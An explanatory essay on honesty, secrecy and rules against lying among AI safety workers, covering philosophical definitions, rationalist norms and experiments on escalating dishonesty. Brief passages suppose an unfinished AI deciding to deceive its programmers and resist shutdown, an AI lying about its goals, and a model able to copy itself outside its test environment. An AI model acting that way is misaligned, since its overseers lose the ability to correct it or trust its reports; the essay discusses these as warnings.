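# Honesty and secrecy in AI safety work: meta-honesty, refusals to confirm or deny, and rules against lying

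## What counts as lying, misleading, withholding and refusing to answer?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People in the field often know things they are not allowed to share, or think they should not share, such as how an unreleased model did on a test, a flaw in software that millions of people run, or what a colleague said in private. They also need outsiders to believe them, since few outsiders can check how dangerous a model is. Some of their honesty norms come from the rationalists, an internet community, and depend on older philosophical distinctions between lying, misleading, withholding and refusing to answer.

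Suppose a safety researcher works at a frontier AI lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Her team tested whether an unreleased model could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It could, so it failed the test. At a dinner, another guest asks her whether the new model failed any of its dangerous-capability tests. She could answer in at least four ways.

- She can lie: "No, it passed everything."
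- She can mislead him with a true sentence: "It passed the bioweapons test with room to spare."
- She can withhold the answer by changing the subject: "Have you tried the fish?"
- She can refuse: "I can't talk about tests on models we haven't released."

The dinner is invented, but the predicament is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Anyone at OpenAI who knew before the announcement could have faced the guest's question.

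### When a statement is a lie

Philosophers don't all agree on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) presents the traditional one, which says that a person lies when she makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends him to believe it is true. "No, it passed everything" meets all four conditions.

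She has to make a statement, which requires words or some other conventional sign. A shake of the head would do; a fake smile would not. It follows that nobody can lie merely by leaving something unsaid, unless silence itself counts as an answer. (In a Californian case of 1987, a prospective juror who kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions ended up guilty of perjury.)

She also has to believe that the statement is false, whether or not it is, so an honest mistake is not a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the guards find him there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Likewise, the researcher would still have lied to the guest if the lab had rescored the test that afternoon and the model had passed after all.

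The remaining conditions concern the hearer. The researcher must address the person she wants to fool, and she must want him to believe her. Suppose she tells a colleague who knows better that the model passed, speaking loudly so that a reporter at the next table will overhear and believe it. On the traditional definition, she deceives the reporter without lying to him. Some philosophers find this result odd enough to rewrite the definition. The hearer doesn't have to believe a statement for it to be a lie.

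### Whether a liar must aim to deceive

The main dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Suppose the guest has already seen a leaked copy of the score, and the researcher knows this. She still says "It passed", because her employer only disciplines people who confirm leaks. She isn't trying to change his mind about anything, so she hasn't lied on the traditional definition, but many people would say that she has.

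The philosopher Thomas Carson built a similar case around a student who tells a dean that he did not cheat. The dean knows that he did, but punishes only those who confess. Carson argues that the student lies because he warrants, or in a sense guarantees, the truth of what he says, whether or not he hopes to convince anyone. Roy Sorensen gives a less demanding definition, in which lying is asserting what one does not believe. For Andreas Stokke, lying is trying to get a falsehood accepted as common ground for the conversation.

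These accounts were supposed to help with statements that both people know are false, but it is hard to see what guarantee the speaker could be giving in such cases. Carson himself says that two cynical negotiators are not lying when they misstate their final price, each knowing that the other does the same, because neither warrants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by the same reasoning, the student does not seem to be lying either.

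The dispute matters less for lab secrets than for the theory of language. In *Lying and Deception*, Fallis (2010) mentions a fallback for the traditional view, which is that it may still capture the sort of lie philosophers chiefly care about even if its critics are right. Someone who denies a test result to keep it secret nearly always wants the hearer to believe the denial. For such cases it is enough to define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it.

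Writers also disagree about how broadly to define lying. Sissela Bok defines a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that is stated, which would make the true sentence about the bioweapons test a lie. Others also count silence meant to deceive. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius defined lying more narrowly. He held that a lie in the strict sense must violate the hearer's right to judge freely, a right that people can give up or forfeit. Under that definition, a researcher who had persuaded herself that the guest had no such right could tell him the model passed and deny that she lied. Bok objects that such definitions are too narrow, because one can surely lie to a would-be murderer, whether or not one should.

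### Misleading, withholding and refusing

Misleading means causing a false belief without saying anything false. Philosophers call a true statement made for this purpose a palter. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

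This works because people interpret each other on the assumption that both are cooperating, as Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation*. Among other things, they expect an answer to be relevant and as informative as the exchange requires. The guest asked about all the tests, and the researcher told him about one. A cooperative speaker who knew of a failure would have mentioned it, so the guest concludes that there was none. He has inferred this false belief himself from a true sentence and an ordinary assumption about how people talk. If he notices the omission and asks about the other tests, she has tried to mislead him and failed.

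Some philosophers use "deceive" only for what people do on purpose and let "mislead" cover accidents. On this usage, a careless researcher could mislead the guest without meaning to, for instance by mentioning the bioweapons test simply because she had worked on it.

Withholding means not telling someone something, without trying to make them believe anything false. The guest who hears about the fish learns nothing about the model, but he doesn't form a false belief about it either. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would nonetheless count some withholding as deception, including keeping someone from gaining a true belief and merely letting an error stand. If the guest says, "I suppose it passed, then," and the researcher hands him the salt without answering, she may well have deceived him by omission on their view. Others object that keeping someone from gaining a true belief isn't deception,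 because it only leaves the person ignorant.

So the remark about the fish is hard to classify from the words alone. The researcher is withholding if she only wants to avoid the topic, but she is trying to mislead him if she chats about the fish hoping he will take her ease as a sign of good news. An observer might not be able to tell which she is doing.

Someone who refuses to answer withholds information openly. Grice distinguished a speaker who quietly violates an expectation of conversation, and so may mislead, from one who openly opts out of it. His example of opting out was "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The University of Edinburgh's *Pragmatics > Implicature* gives the more familiar "No comment". The guest learns that this person will not answer and can ask somebody else.

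He may learn more than that. If the researcher always reports good results cheerfully, her refusal tonight reveals that the result is bad. Denials can also reveal information. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, trains its staff to handle sensitive questions with prepared answers and live mock questioning. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists, among the easy slips, confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since each such answer narrows down what it does have. Answering that one can neither confirm nor deny is called glomarization, and it protects a secret fully only if the speaker gives the same answer when there is nothing to hide.

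### Secrets that outsiders know about, and secrets they do not

Unlike the guest, people often don't know enough to ask about what is being kept from them. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) uses a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988. A secret is shallow if, for example, an employee has heard that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance but not what anyone said there, and deep if she has no idea that there was a meeting. Pozen, who writes about governments, treats the two as ends of a scale. A secret's place on the scale depends on how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

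A secret can move along the scale in a few days. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. Before that, the secret was close to the deep end for nearly everyone outside the two companies and the government. Now the public knows that the weaknesses exist, and that the companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Lucas Sato of METR made a smaller disclosure of this kind when he listed what his organisation had cut from its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The list included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, so readers knew that these existed but could not see them.

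A refusal can hide what a secret is while revealing that there is one. Saying "I can't talk about tests on models we haven't released" keeps the test result from the guest but reveals that the lab has unreleased models. That does no harm if he already knew. But if the existence of this particular model is secret, a refusal that mentions it turns a deep secret into a shallow one, whereas the remark about the fish might keep it deep.

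### The rationalists and the literal-truth rule

The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs in the 2000s and 2010s, especially LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to form accurate beliefs and act well on them, with a focus on probability theory and the biases psychologists have found in human judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded LessWrong in 2009, having earlier founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the danger AI poses to human survival.

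The rationalist community's norms reached AI safety workers mainly because many of them belonged to the community or read the same essays. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, Metz (2025) reported for *The New York Times* that the rationalists were discussing the risks of AI years before ChatGPT, and that they regularly meet people from the technology industry at the Lighthaven complex in Berkeley. When people from these circles took jobs that required keeping secrets, they already had terms for arguing about honesty.

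The simplest norm is the literal-truth rule, which forbids saying what you believe to be literally false. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Meta-Honesty*, calls it the wizard's code, after Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which a wizard may keep the truth to himself or tell it in subtle ways, but whatever he says is true. Yudkowsky's fuller wording forbids saying what you believe to be false when people will probably go on thinking that you believe it. That condition allows the standard exceptions, including quoting someone else's false statement and telling a joke, even one that the listener only recognises ten seconds later. Novelists and actors do not break the rule either, but a writer who presented an invented story as a thinly disguised true one would.

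The literal-truth rule is close to the traditional ban on lying but differs in places. Yudkowsky's wording concerns what listeners will think the speaker believes, and does not mention the speaker's intention. Suppose a crime boss tells a man he suspects of informing that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss does not expect the man to believe this, only to think that the boss believes it. He has broken the literal-truth rule without lying in the traditional sense. The rule also covers small talk, so someone who feels horrible would break it by answering "Fine". Yudkowsky suggests "Getting along" instead.

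At the dinner, only "No, it passed everything" breaks the rule, while the sentence about the bioweapons test complies with it. Yudkowsky says he has never urged others to follow the rule, partly because it takes quick verbal reflexes. He also says he would break it to hide a fugitive whose safety depends on nobody suspecting a secret. Under meta-honesty, his proposed replacement, people would be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and would never lie about when they would lie.

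### What safety workers hold back

The researcher in the dinner example could have several reasons at once to keep the failed test secret, and not all of them come from her employer. Some true information could cause harm if it spread, and people in AI safety call this an infohazard. If a model wrote out workable steps towards a dangerous pathogen during a test, she would have grounds to keep the transcript to herself even if she had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

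Security flaws are a special case because the danger can pass once somebody fixes them or everyone moves to another system, so how much detail people withhold depends on the remaining danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two new attacks, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The findings that Anthropic announced with OpenAI in December concern cryptography that the internet relies on, and the methods stayed private.

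Trade secrets protect a company's commercial advantage. At an AI lab they can include algorithms and training data. *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* (Dreyfuss, 2024) gives both as examples of information that the public may need but that reverse engineering and independent invention do not reveal. Dreyfuss also calls these "deep secrets", but in a different sense from Scheppele's, since outsiders may know that a company has an algorithm it will not show them.

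Outside evaluators also see results under agreements with the labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which company built it.

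Colleagues also tell each other things in confidence, for example that someone is about to resign or argued against a release and lost. People keep these secrets because of a promise or loyalty to a friend, even if no contract requires it. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a date with someone who does not want others to know about it. He writes that he would not lie to hide it, but would say, "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was last night."

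## Why refuse to lie even when a lie seems to do more good than harm?

Telling a friend "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was last night" does little harm, but honesty can seem much more harmful in other cases. In the 2000s, people kept advising Yudkowsky to lie about the Singularity, the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, because they thought so much was at stake that a lie was a minor wrong. They wanted him to say the Singularity was certain to come sooner than he really expected, so that more of the public would pay attention. Occasionally someone even suggested promising Christians that AI would create their heaven, or promising the US government that AI would make it dominant forever.

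Yudkowsky turned them down, and in October 2008 he explained why in a series of blog posts. As a consequentialist, he judges actions by their results, so he could not simply reply that lying is wrong in itself. In one of the posts, *Ethical Injunctions*, he answered that some rules, which he calls ethical injunctions, are worth keeping even when you have worked out that breaking them would do more good, because you have probably worked it out wrongly. His first example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, since you are far more likely to be mistaken than right in thinking you should.

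### Why a good argument for a lie is weak evidence

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky traces these mistakes to evolution. He suggests that our ancestors often seized power sincerely believing that the tribe needed them to, and then used it for themselves. We may have inherited their tendency to find noble reasons for doing what benefits us. If so, a man's certainty that everyone would be better off with him in charge is weak evidence that they would be, because he would probably feel certain either way.

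The evolutionary explanation for the bias is speculative, but the argument requires only that the bias exists. A lie that brings in donations or followers benefits the liar as well as the cause, so he is likely to misjudge it.

Yudkowsky doesn't give numbers for this, but an invented example shows how even a fairly good judge can approve mostly lies that don't do more good than harm. Suppose a woman is tempted to lie 1,000 times, and 20 of those lies would do more good than harm. She correctly approves 90% of the 20, which is 18, and wrongly approves 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Of the 116 lies she approves, only about 16% would do more good than harm.

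Telling all 116 lies would produce 18 benefits and 98 harms, so it does more good than harm overall only if the average benefit is more than about 5.4 times the average harm. If benefits and harms are roughly the same size, she would do better never to lie, even though she would miss all 20 chances to help.

The result depends heavily on how often she approves a bad lie. At a rate of 1%, she would approve about ten bad lies, and most of her approvals would be right. At 30%, she would approve 294, and the average benefit of a good lie would have to be more than 16 times the average harm of a bad one for her approvals to do more good than harm. The example shows that if helpful lies are rare, even a fairly good judge can be wrong about most of the lies she approves. It can't show that people should never trust themselves, because Yudkowsky doesn't measure how often they approve bad lies. He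 compares helpful lies to lottery tickets, because some tickets win but nobody can justify buying one without knowing which.

He also thinks that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong, for reasons the person never considered. Lies are a plausible example, partly because protecting one lie can require others. Suppose 97 of the 98 bad lies do an ordinary amount of harm and the last does 100 times as much. To offset the total harm, the average benefit would then have to be about 11 times the ordinary harm. Someone who had seen only the ordinary cases would still estimate 5.4 times.

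### Whether people can correct for the bias

A person who knows about these problems can, in principle, correct for them. If only 16% of the lies she approves would help, she can require a bigger expected benefit before she tells one. Yudkowsky answers that she would be making the correction with the same brain that misjudged the lies. She has to estimate her own error rate, and when she wants to lie she has a motive to underestimate it.

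He has also noticed that people who rethink their ethics always seem to conclude that they are allowed to be more lenient. If they were correcting errors, some of them should come out stricter, as he says he did. He thinks it is silly to wait until you are tempted before working out whether your judgment on that occasion is better than the ethical rules you inherited, though he doesn't claim that the rules are always better.

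Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of an unfinished AI whose programmers are still working on its goals. If it concludes that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation is that they made a mistake in its goals. He would want it to shut down at that point without deliberating further, because a faulty system would probably decide against shutting down. People can't be built that way, but a person can decide in advance to treat the thought "I should deceive the people who check my work" as a sign that something has gone wrong.

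His other evidence comes from his own career. He once believed that a superintelligent machine would do what was right, if there was such a thing as right, and he was in a hurry to start writing code. When he realised he needed to do more basic research first, he could tell his supporters what he had thought before and what had changed his mind. If he had told them his theory was sure to work and the Singularity was ten years off, he would have had no honest way to explain the change of plan.

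He thinks his ethics left him able to recover from mistakes he had not foreseen, though he allows that he may be imagining the effect. This is only his own account, and he concedes that a practised liar might become expert at explaining away such reversals. Still, people planning a lie are likely to overlook that it could make their mistakes harder to recover from, because they don't expect to change their minds.

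### When human extinction is at stake

The most serious objection to ethical injunctions is that a lie might save humanity. Many people in AI safety think that AI could kill everyone. If a lie had a fair chance of preventing that, its benefit would seem to be millions of times greater than the harm of an ordinary lie, and it would hardly matter whether the required ratio of benefit to harm was 5.4 or 16. On this view, a 16% chance of saving humanity would easily justify the lie.

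But her estimate of the benefit comes from the same faulty judgement. The 5.4 applies to the lies' actual benefits, not the benefits she expects. Someone who tends to approve bad lies probably also tends to overrate what they would achieve. If she works in AI safety, many of the 98 bad lies may have looked to her like ways to help save the world.

Yudkowsky gives a wartime example that could support either side. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. When a watchman found them, Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to ignore them. Haukelid considered warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", but he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. If he is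 right, even one of the best candidates for a justified deception achieved far less than the saboteurs had reason to hope.

The reply lowers the estimate, but not to zero. Suppose she thinks her reasoning has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. A thousandth of an enormous benefit still outweighs an ordinary harm, so the lie is a bad bet only if the possible harm is enormous too.

In AI safety, higher stakes often increase the harms of a lie as well as its benefits. If a researcher exaggerates a test result to frighten a government into acting and is caught, the government may not believe the next warning, which might be true. If the threat of extinction multiplies the benefits and the harms by the same factor, the required ratio of benefits to harms is still 5.4, and she is no closer to meeting it. But if it multiplies only the benefits, distrust of her own judgement is not enough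 to rule out the lie.

Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind. He writes that he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold no matter what a person knows. He considers it a dodge to say that no human could ever be certain enough that killing one person would save five. He also wouldn't impose the rule on a society of AIs that made accurate estimates. He adds that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

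### Kant's murderer and rule consequentialism

Immanuel Kant defended a stricter rule on different grounds. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejected this in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), arguing that you must not lie even to the murderer. But the duty covers only statements you cannot avoid making, so you don't have to answer if you can stay silent.

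Kant's main reason is that a lie wrongs humanity in general even if it wrongs no one in particular. It helps to destroy people's trust in each other's declarations, and contracts would lose their force without that trust.

He also argues that a liar must answer for whatever follows. Suppose you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped away without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks you could justly be blamed, because if you had told the truth the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. This argument is weak because telling the truth is much more likely to get the friend killed, and Kant excuses that death as an accident while blaming the liar for one that was just as accidental.

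Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, writes that Kant's essay has scared more students off his moral theory than anything else he wrote. Interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

Yudkowsky's argument has much less force in the case of the murderer at the door. The householder has little to gain for himself by lying and knows what the murderer wants, so he is unlikely to be fooling himself about whether the lie would help. Someone who lies to raise money for a cause is more likely to fool himself, because the benefits are remote and he shares in them. Kant's rule forbids the lie in both cases, even for someone whose judgement was perfect.

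Rule consequentialists come closer to Yudkowsky's view. They judge an action by whether it follows the rules that have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should determine the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule."

Critics find this refusal incoherent. If rules matter only because of the good they do, why keep one when breaking it would do more good? *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* repeats the charge that refusing to look at the individual action is "rather arbitrary". An ethical injunction avoids most of this difficulty, because the person who keeps it only thinks that breaking it would do more good, and she has reasons to doubt her judgment.

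The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism forbids lying but adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether this disaster rule is too vague. For AI safety workers, a bigger problem than vagueness is how often the rule could apply. Extinction is a disaster on any reading, so someone who thought AI was likely to cause it could invoke the disaster rule every working day, and the rule against lying would do little to restrain them.

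### Choosing as if everyone will know

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason for honesty that applies even to people who judge consequences well. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) says that he picks the action whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that his choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would make it. If he is tempted to pass on a secret, he considers what would have happened if the person who told him had known he would do so. Usually that person would not have told him the secret, and he would have lost more as a result than he could gain by passing it on.

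Suppose the researcher at the dinner tries this before saying "No, it passed everything." She must imagine that everyone knows she gives this answer when a model has failed. The guest would not be fooled, and nobody would believe her when a model really did pass. Her true sentence about the bioweapons test has the same problem, since people who knew how she used such sentences would distrust them too. Christiano thinks an ally who keeps his word only in the literal sense is hardly more useful than one with no scruples at all. His standard is therefore stricter than the literal-truth rule about misleading statements.

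Christiano's definition of integrity allows some lies. He writes that he will probably lie if "I don't think I should answer that" would itself reveal what he wants to hide. He thinks people could predict this from his definition and that it fits common-sense ideas of being a good person. But a refusal often reveals something about a lab's secrets, so a lab employee who followed this approach could lie quite often.

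Most people won't find out what Christiano did, but he argues that they still have to base their expectations of him on something, such as his past behaviour, his reputation, the behaviour of similar people or their own reading of his character. Nearly all of these depend to some degree on how he actually makes decisions.

Christiano also thinks that people react more strongly to bad behaviour they were unlikely to catch. In his example, Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. If she reacts ten times as strongly in the second case, Bob's expected penalty is the same in both (0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10). She has reason to react more strongly because deterring something she rarely catches takes a heavier penalty, and because she has less other evidence about how Bob behaves when he thinks nobody will notice. The factor of ten comes from a rough argument, not a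 measurement, and Christiano admits that heavier penalties may also hurt Alice more. Part of his case relies on updateless decision theory, under which a person follows the policy that would have looked best before he learned the details of his situation.

Even if honesty has the best consequences, people may not trust someone who is honest for that reason, because they will wonder what that person will do when the consequences change. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we more easily trust a person who abhors lying than one who is protecting a reputation, and suggests that Christiano's kind of integrity may arouse the same suspicion. About six years after his post, Christiano commented that he still broadly endorsed it but no longer thought that consequences were the most important justification. He suspected that his earlier attempts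 to justify moral norms by their consequences alone had involved some motivated reasoning.

His approach does give a better answer to the extinction objection. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008. If you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, and others can guess this about you, they will stop believing you at that moment, even if you have estimated the lie's benefit perfectly. This matters most to people whose work includes warning others, since their warnings are useless if nobody believes them.

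### Rules with known exceptions

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, tries to work out which hard rules apply to AI safety work. He gives two reasons for a rule against assassinating bad leaders. The first is that you may be wrong that the killing would do good. The second is that, even if you are right, far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refrain from assassination.

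Alexander then asks whether he could exaggerate the merits of a very effective charity on his blog. Plenty of people spread mild misinformation online, so he wouldn't be the first to break a working norm, but he still thinks he shouldn't do it. The best rule he can find forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, except when following the rule would leave you at the mercy of opponents who don't. He wouldn't invoke that exception because he had 10% fewer subscribers than he could have had, but he can't name a figure that would justify it and doubts that there is one.

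In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky argues that people give little weight to any rule that isn't presented as absolute. Societies therefore proclaim "Don't kill" as if it had no exceptions, make exceptions for soldiers anyway, and avoid discussing the contradiction. Pretending that the rule has no exceptions at least makes people hesitate before killing.

He thinks "Don't lie" is more dangerous to tamper with, because most people don't even claim to treat it as absolute. His own proposal runs this risk, since meta-honesty asks people to be open about when they would lie. He tries to limit the damage by requiring them to be willing to publicly defend every exception as a case where even an unusually honest person should lie. His account of how people treat rules is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it.

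Kant thought that if a man is asked whether he is about to tell the truth and first wants to consider possible exceptions, he is already a potential liar. But Kant accepted that people may need to define more precisely how a rule applies to actual cases.

A similar disagreement followed Alexander's essay. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that whether someone breaks such a rule depends on what that person believes and intends. One commenter objected that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short and clear, and that adding an instruction to use your judgement would make it basically worthless for coordinating a community. The author replied that the commandment already means something closer to "do not murder", since people don't think driving breaks it, even though driving sometimes kills.

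An exception weakens a rule less when other people can tell whether it applies. If a safety researcher said she would lie to hide a fugitive from killers, she would lose little credibility, because her listeners would know that they were not hunting anyone. But if she said she would lie whenever enough was at stake, they would have to guess how high she thought the stakes were. Since she believes that AI may kill everyone, they would have to doubt most of what she told them about AI.

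## Does one lie force a person into further lies?

A liar may have to tell more lies than she planned. Yudkowsky argued this in two posts from October 2008. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, he claims that facts leave traces in other facts, so anyone who protects a lie may have to lie about the traces too. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, he adds that people who defend a lie against good reasoning end up attacking the rules of reasoning.

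### How a cover story grows

Yudkowsky argues that a liar has to fit her story to facts she may never have heard of. In his example, someone picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that she found it on a beach. She doesn't know what geologists know about rocks, so she can't tell whether the pebble's shape or minerals will give her away.

In another of his examples, a man says he was away on a business trip. When his questioner asks what it was about, he says he can't discuss negotiations with a major client. She is pleased that his firm trusts him with such work and wants to phone his boss to thank him. The man replies that his boss isn't in the office.

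The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose an evaluator at a testing organisation spends a week in March checking whether an unreleased model can copy itself to outside computers, and finds that it can. In May a government official asks her about the test, and she says, "We never ran it."

The organisation's compute logs show 600 hours of processor time under her name that week. She can say she was debugging, but debugging normally produces a bug report, so she writes one and backdates it. Her calendar lists a meeting called "Self-copying results". She can rename it, but four colleagues still have the original invitation, so they must now tell the same story she does. One of them left for a university in April and doesn't know about the cover story. In September the team drafts a paper on a later version of the model, with a graph comparing it to the March version. She has to invent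 a reason for her co-authors to delete the March result.

The evaluator has to worry only about connected facts that could expose her lie. The compute log is one, but the building's electricity bill for March probably isn't. Yudkowsky points out that a penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could study the Moon and work out whether the penny landed heads or tails.

### The chance that a trace exposes the lie

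Suppose the test left 20 traces, and each independently has a 3% chance of exposing the lie. The chance that none of them exposes it is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the chance of exposure is about 46%. If the evaluator had thought of only eight of the traces, she would have put the chance of exposure at about 22%. Yudkowsky thinks liars commonly make this kind of mistake.

Her cover stories can make exposure more likely. Suppose she explains away five of the traces completely, but each explanation leaves four new ones, as the debugging story did when it required a bug report. She now has 35 traces, and the chance of exposure rises to about 66%. If every trace is equally risky, an explanation helps her only if it removes more traces than it creates.

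The traces probably aren't independent, because most of them matter only if somebody investigates. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an investigation, in which each trace would have an independent 30% chance of exposing the lie, and no chance of exposure otherwise. Each trace still has a 3% chance of exposing her, but the chance that at least one does falls from 46% to about 10%, because an investigation would almost certainly catch her but probably won't happen. Twenty 3% chances can combine to give anything from 3%, if all the traces would expose her in the same circumstances, to 60%, if each would expose her in different circumstances.

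The calculation also leaves out traces that are harmless separately but damaging together. A week of processor time or one oddly named meeting proves little by itself, but an official who knew about both would ask better questions.

### Lies that nobody checks

Many lies leave no evidence that anyone would bother to check. If a dinner guest says she loved the fish when she didn't, her host is unlikely to investigate. One reader of Yudkowsky's first post commented that an amazing number of lies go undetected because people don't care. Another gave the example of an AI that lied about its goals, and saw no way to catch the lie until the AI acted on those goals.

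Even the pebble lie might have worked. A geologist commented that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. Yudkowsky added this to his second post in a footnote that ends "Case in point", presumably because he hadn't known enough about pebbles to predict it, though here the fact he didn't know would have helped the liar.

People are bad at detecting lies from the liar's face and voice alone. In the experiment reported in *Lie to my face* (2021), people lied to each other in person, and the hearers caught about 48% of the lies, no better than chance.

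Famous scandals give a misleading picture because people rarely hear about successful lies. Suppose 1,000 people each tell a serious lie, and 50 of them get caught after telling many more lies to protect the first. Newspaper readers learn only about those 50 and may conclude that one lie always leads to more, even though most of the other 950 may never have had to mention the subject again.

Yudkowsky accepts that many liars get away with it. He claims only that lies are often less safe than the liars believe. The scandals support this, since the liars in them presumably expected to succeed. Lies can also become less safe with time. He mentions rapists convicted years later on evidence they hadn't realised they could leave. One commenter expected that within 20 years technology would make everyone's digital trail easy to search. If so, the evaluator can't assume she is safe just because nobody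 has read the compute logs yet.

### From false facts to bad rules of reasoning

Yudkowsky's second claim is that when someone argues back, the lies can spread from particular facts to general laws, and from there to the rules for weighing evidence. His main example is creationism. To persuade a biologist that somebody designed human beings, you would have to lie about the retina, the brain, the proteins in the body and much else. It is easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution. When scientists object, you can misdescribe what they mean by "theory", or what it means when they admit they aren't absolutely certain.

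The evaluator could do the same. If the official finds the compute log, she can tell him that such logs are often wrong. If he points out that the calendar agrees with the log, she can say that nobody should draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence. But evaluators use logs to learn what a model did during a test. If her colleagues believe her, they may ignore the next log that shows a model misbehaving, which could do more harm than the original lie.

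She could instead accept every rule of evidence and say that somebody else used her account. One commenter objected that skilled deceivers, such as the people who write marketing books, know which biases they are exploiting. This objection seems right to me when it comes to lying to others, since a liar can give them bad arguments without believing those arguments.

The claim fits self-deception better. In Yudkowsky's example, a man believes there is a dragon in his garage and, when asked for evidence, says that beliefs about dragons don't need any. He has to weaken his own rule that beliefs need evidence, because otherwise he would have to apply it to the dragon. Yudkowsky thinks most people who repeat bad rules of reasoning are sincere, although they may be passing on a rule that somebody invented to protect a lie. He doesn't show how often bad rules begin that way. He also warns readers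 not to dismiss an argument by accusing its inventor of bad intentions.

### Whether liars escalate in experiments

People might also lie more because they get used to lying. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and two colleagues tested this by giving 80 people repeated chances to lie for money. Sharot and Garrett (2016), in *Why being dishonest is a slippery slope*, distinguish this from other reasons why lies may grow outside the laboratory, such as the need to cover up earlier ones. The experiment is relevant to whether one lie leads to another, but because of this distinction it doesn't test the entanglement argument.

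*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) describes an experiment in which each participant saw photographs of jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, how much money was in them. The partner was secretly working for the experimenters. In some rounds, the participant earned more if the partner guessed too high. To measure dishonesty, the researchers compared the advice from those rounds with what the participant said about the same jars when accuracy paid best.

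In the first experiment, with 55 people, participants overstated the amount by about £7 on average when they gained at their partner's expense, and by about £13 when both gained. They didn't overstate it when doing so would have cost them money. Over 60 rounds, the overstatements grew in both conditions where participants gained from lying. The correlation between the round number and the average overstatement was 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both gained. These correlations make the trend look steadier than it was for any one person, because averaging over 55 people removes much of the variation. Engelmann and Fehr call the increase "small but gradual".

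In the first experiment, lies grew when both the participant and the partner gained. In the second, with 25 people, they grew when only the participant gained but not when only the partner did. This might reassure someone who would lie purely for the good of humanity, but lies for a cause often benefit the liar too.

The researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants from the first experiment. As the lies accumulated, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to a lie of a given size, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in the size of the next lie. One explanation is that lying gradually stops feeling bad. Engelmann and Fehr want more evidence for this, such as measurements of bodily arousal.

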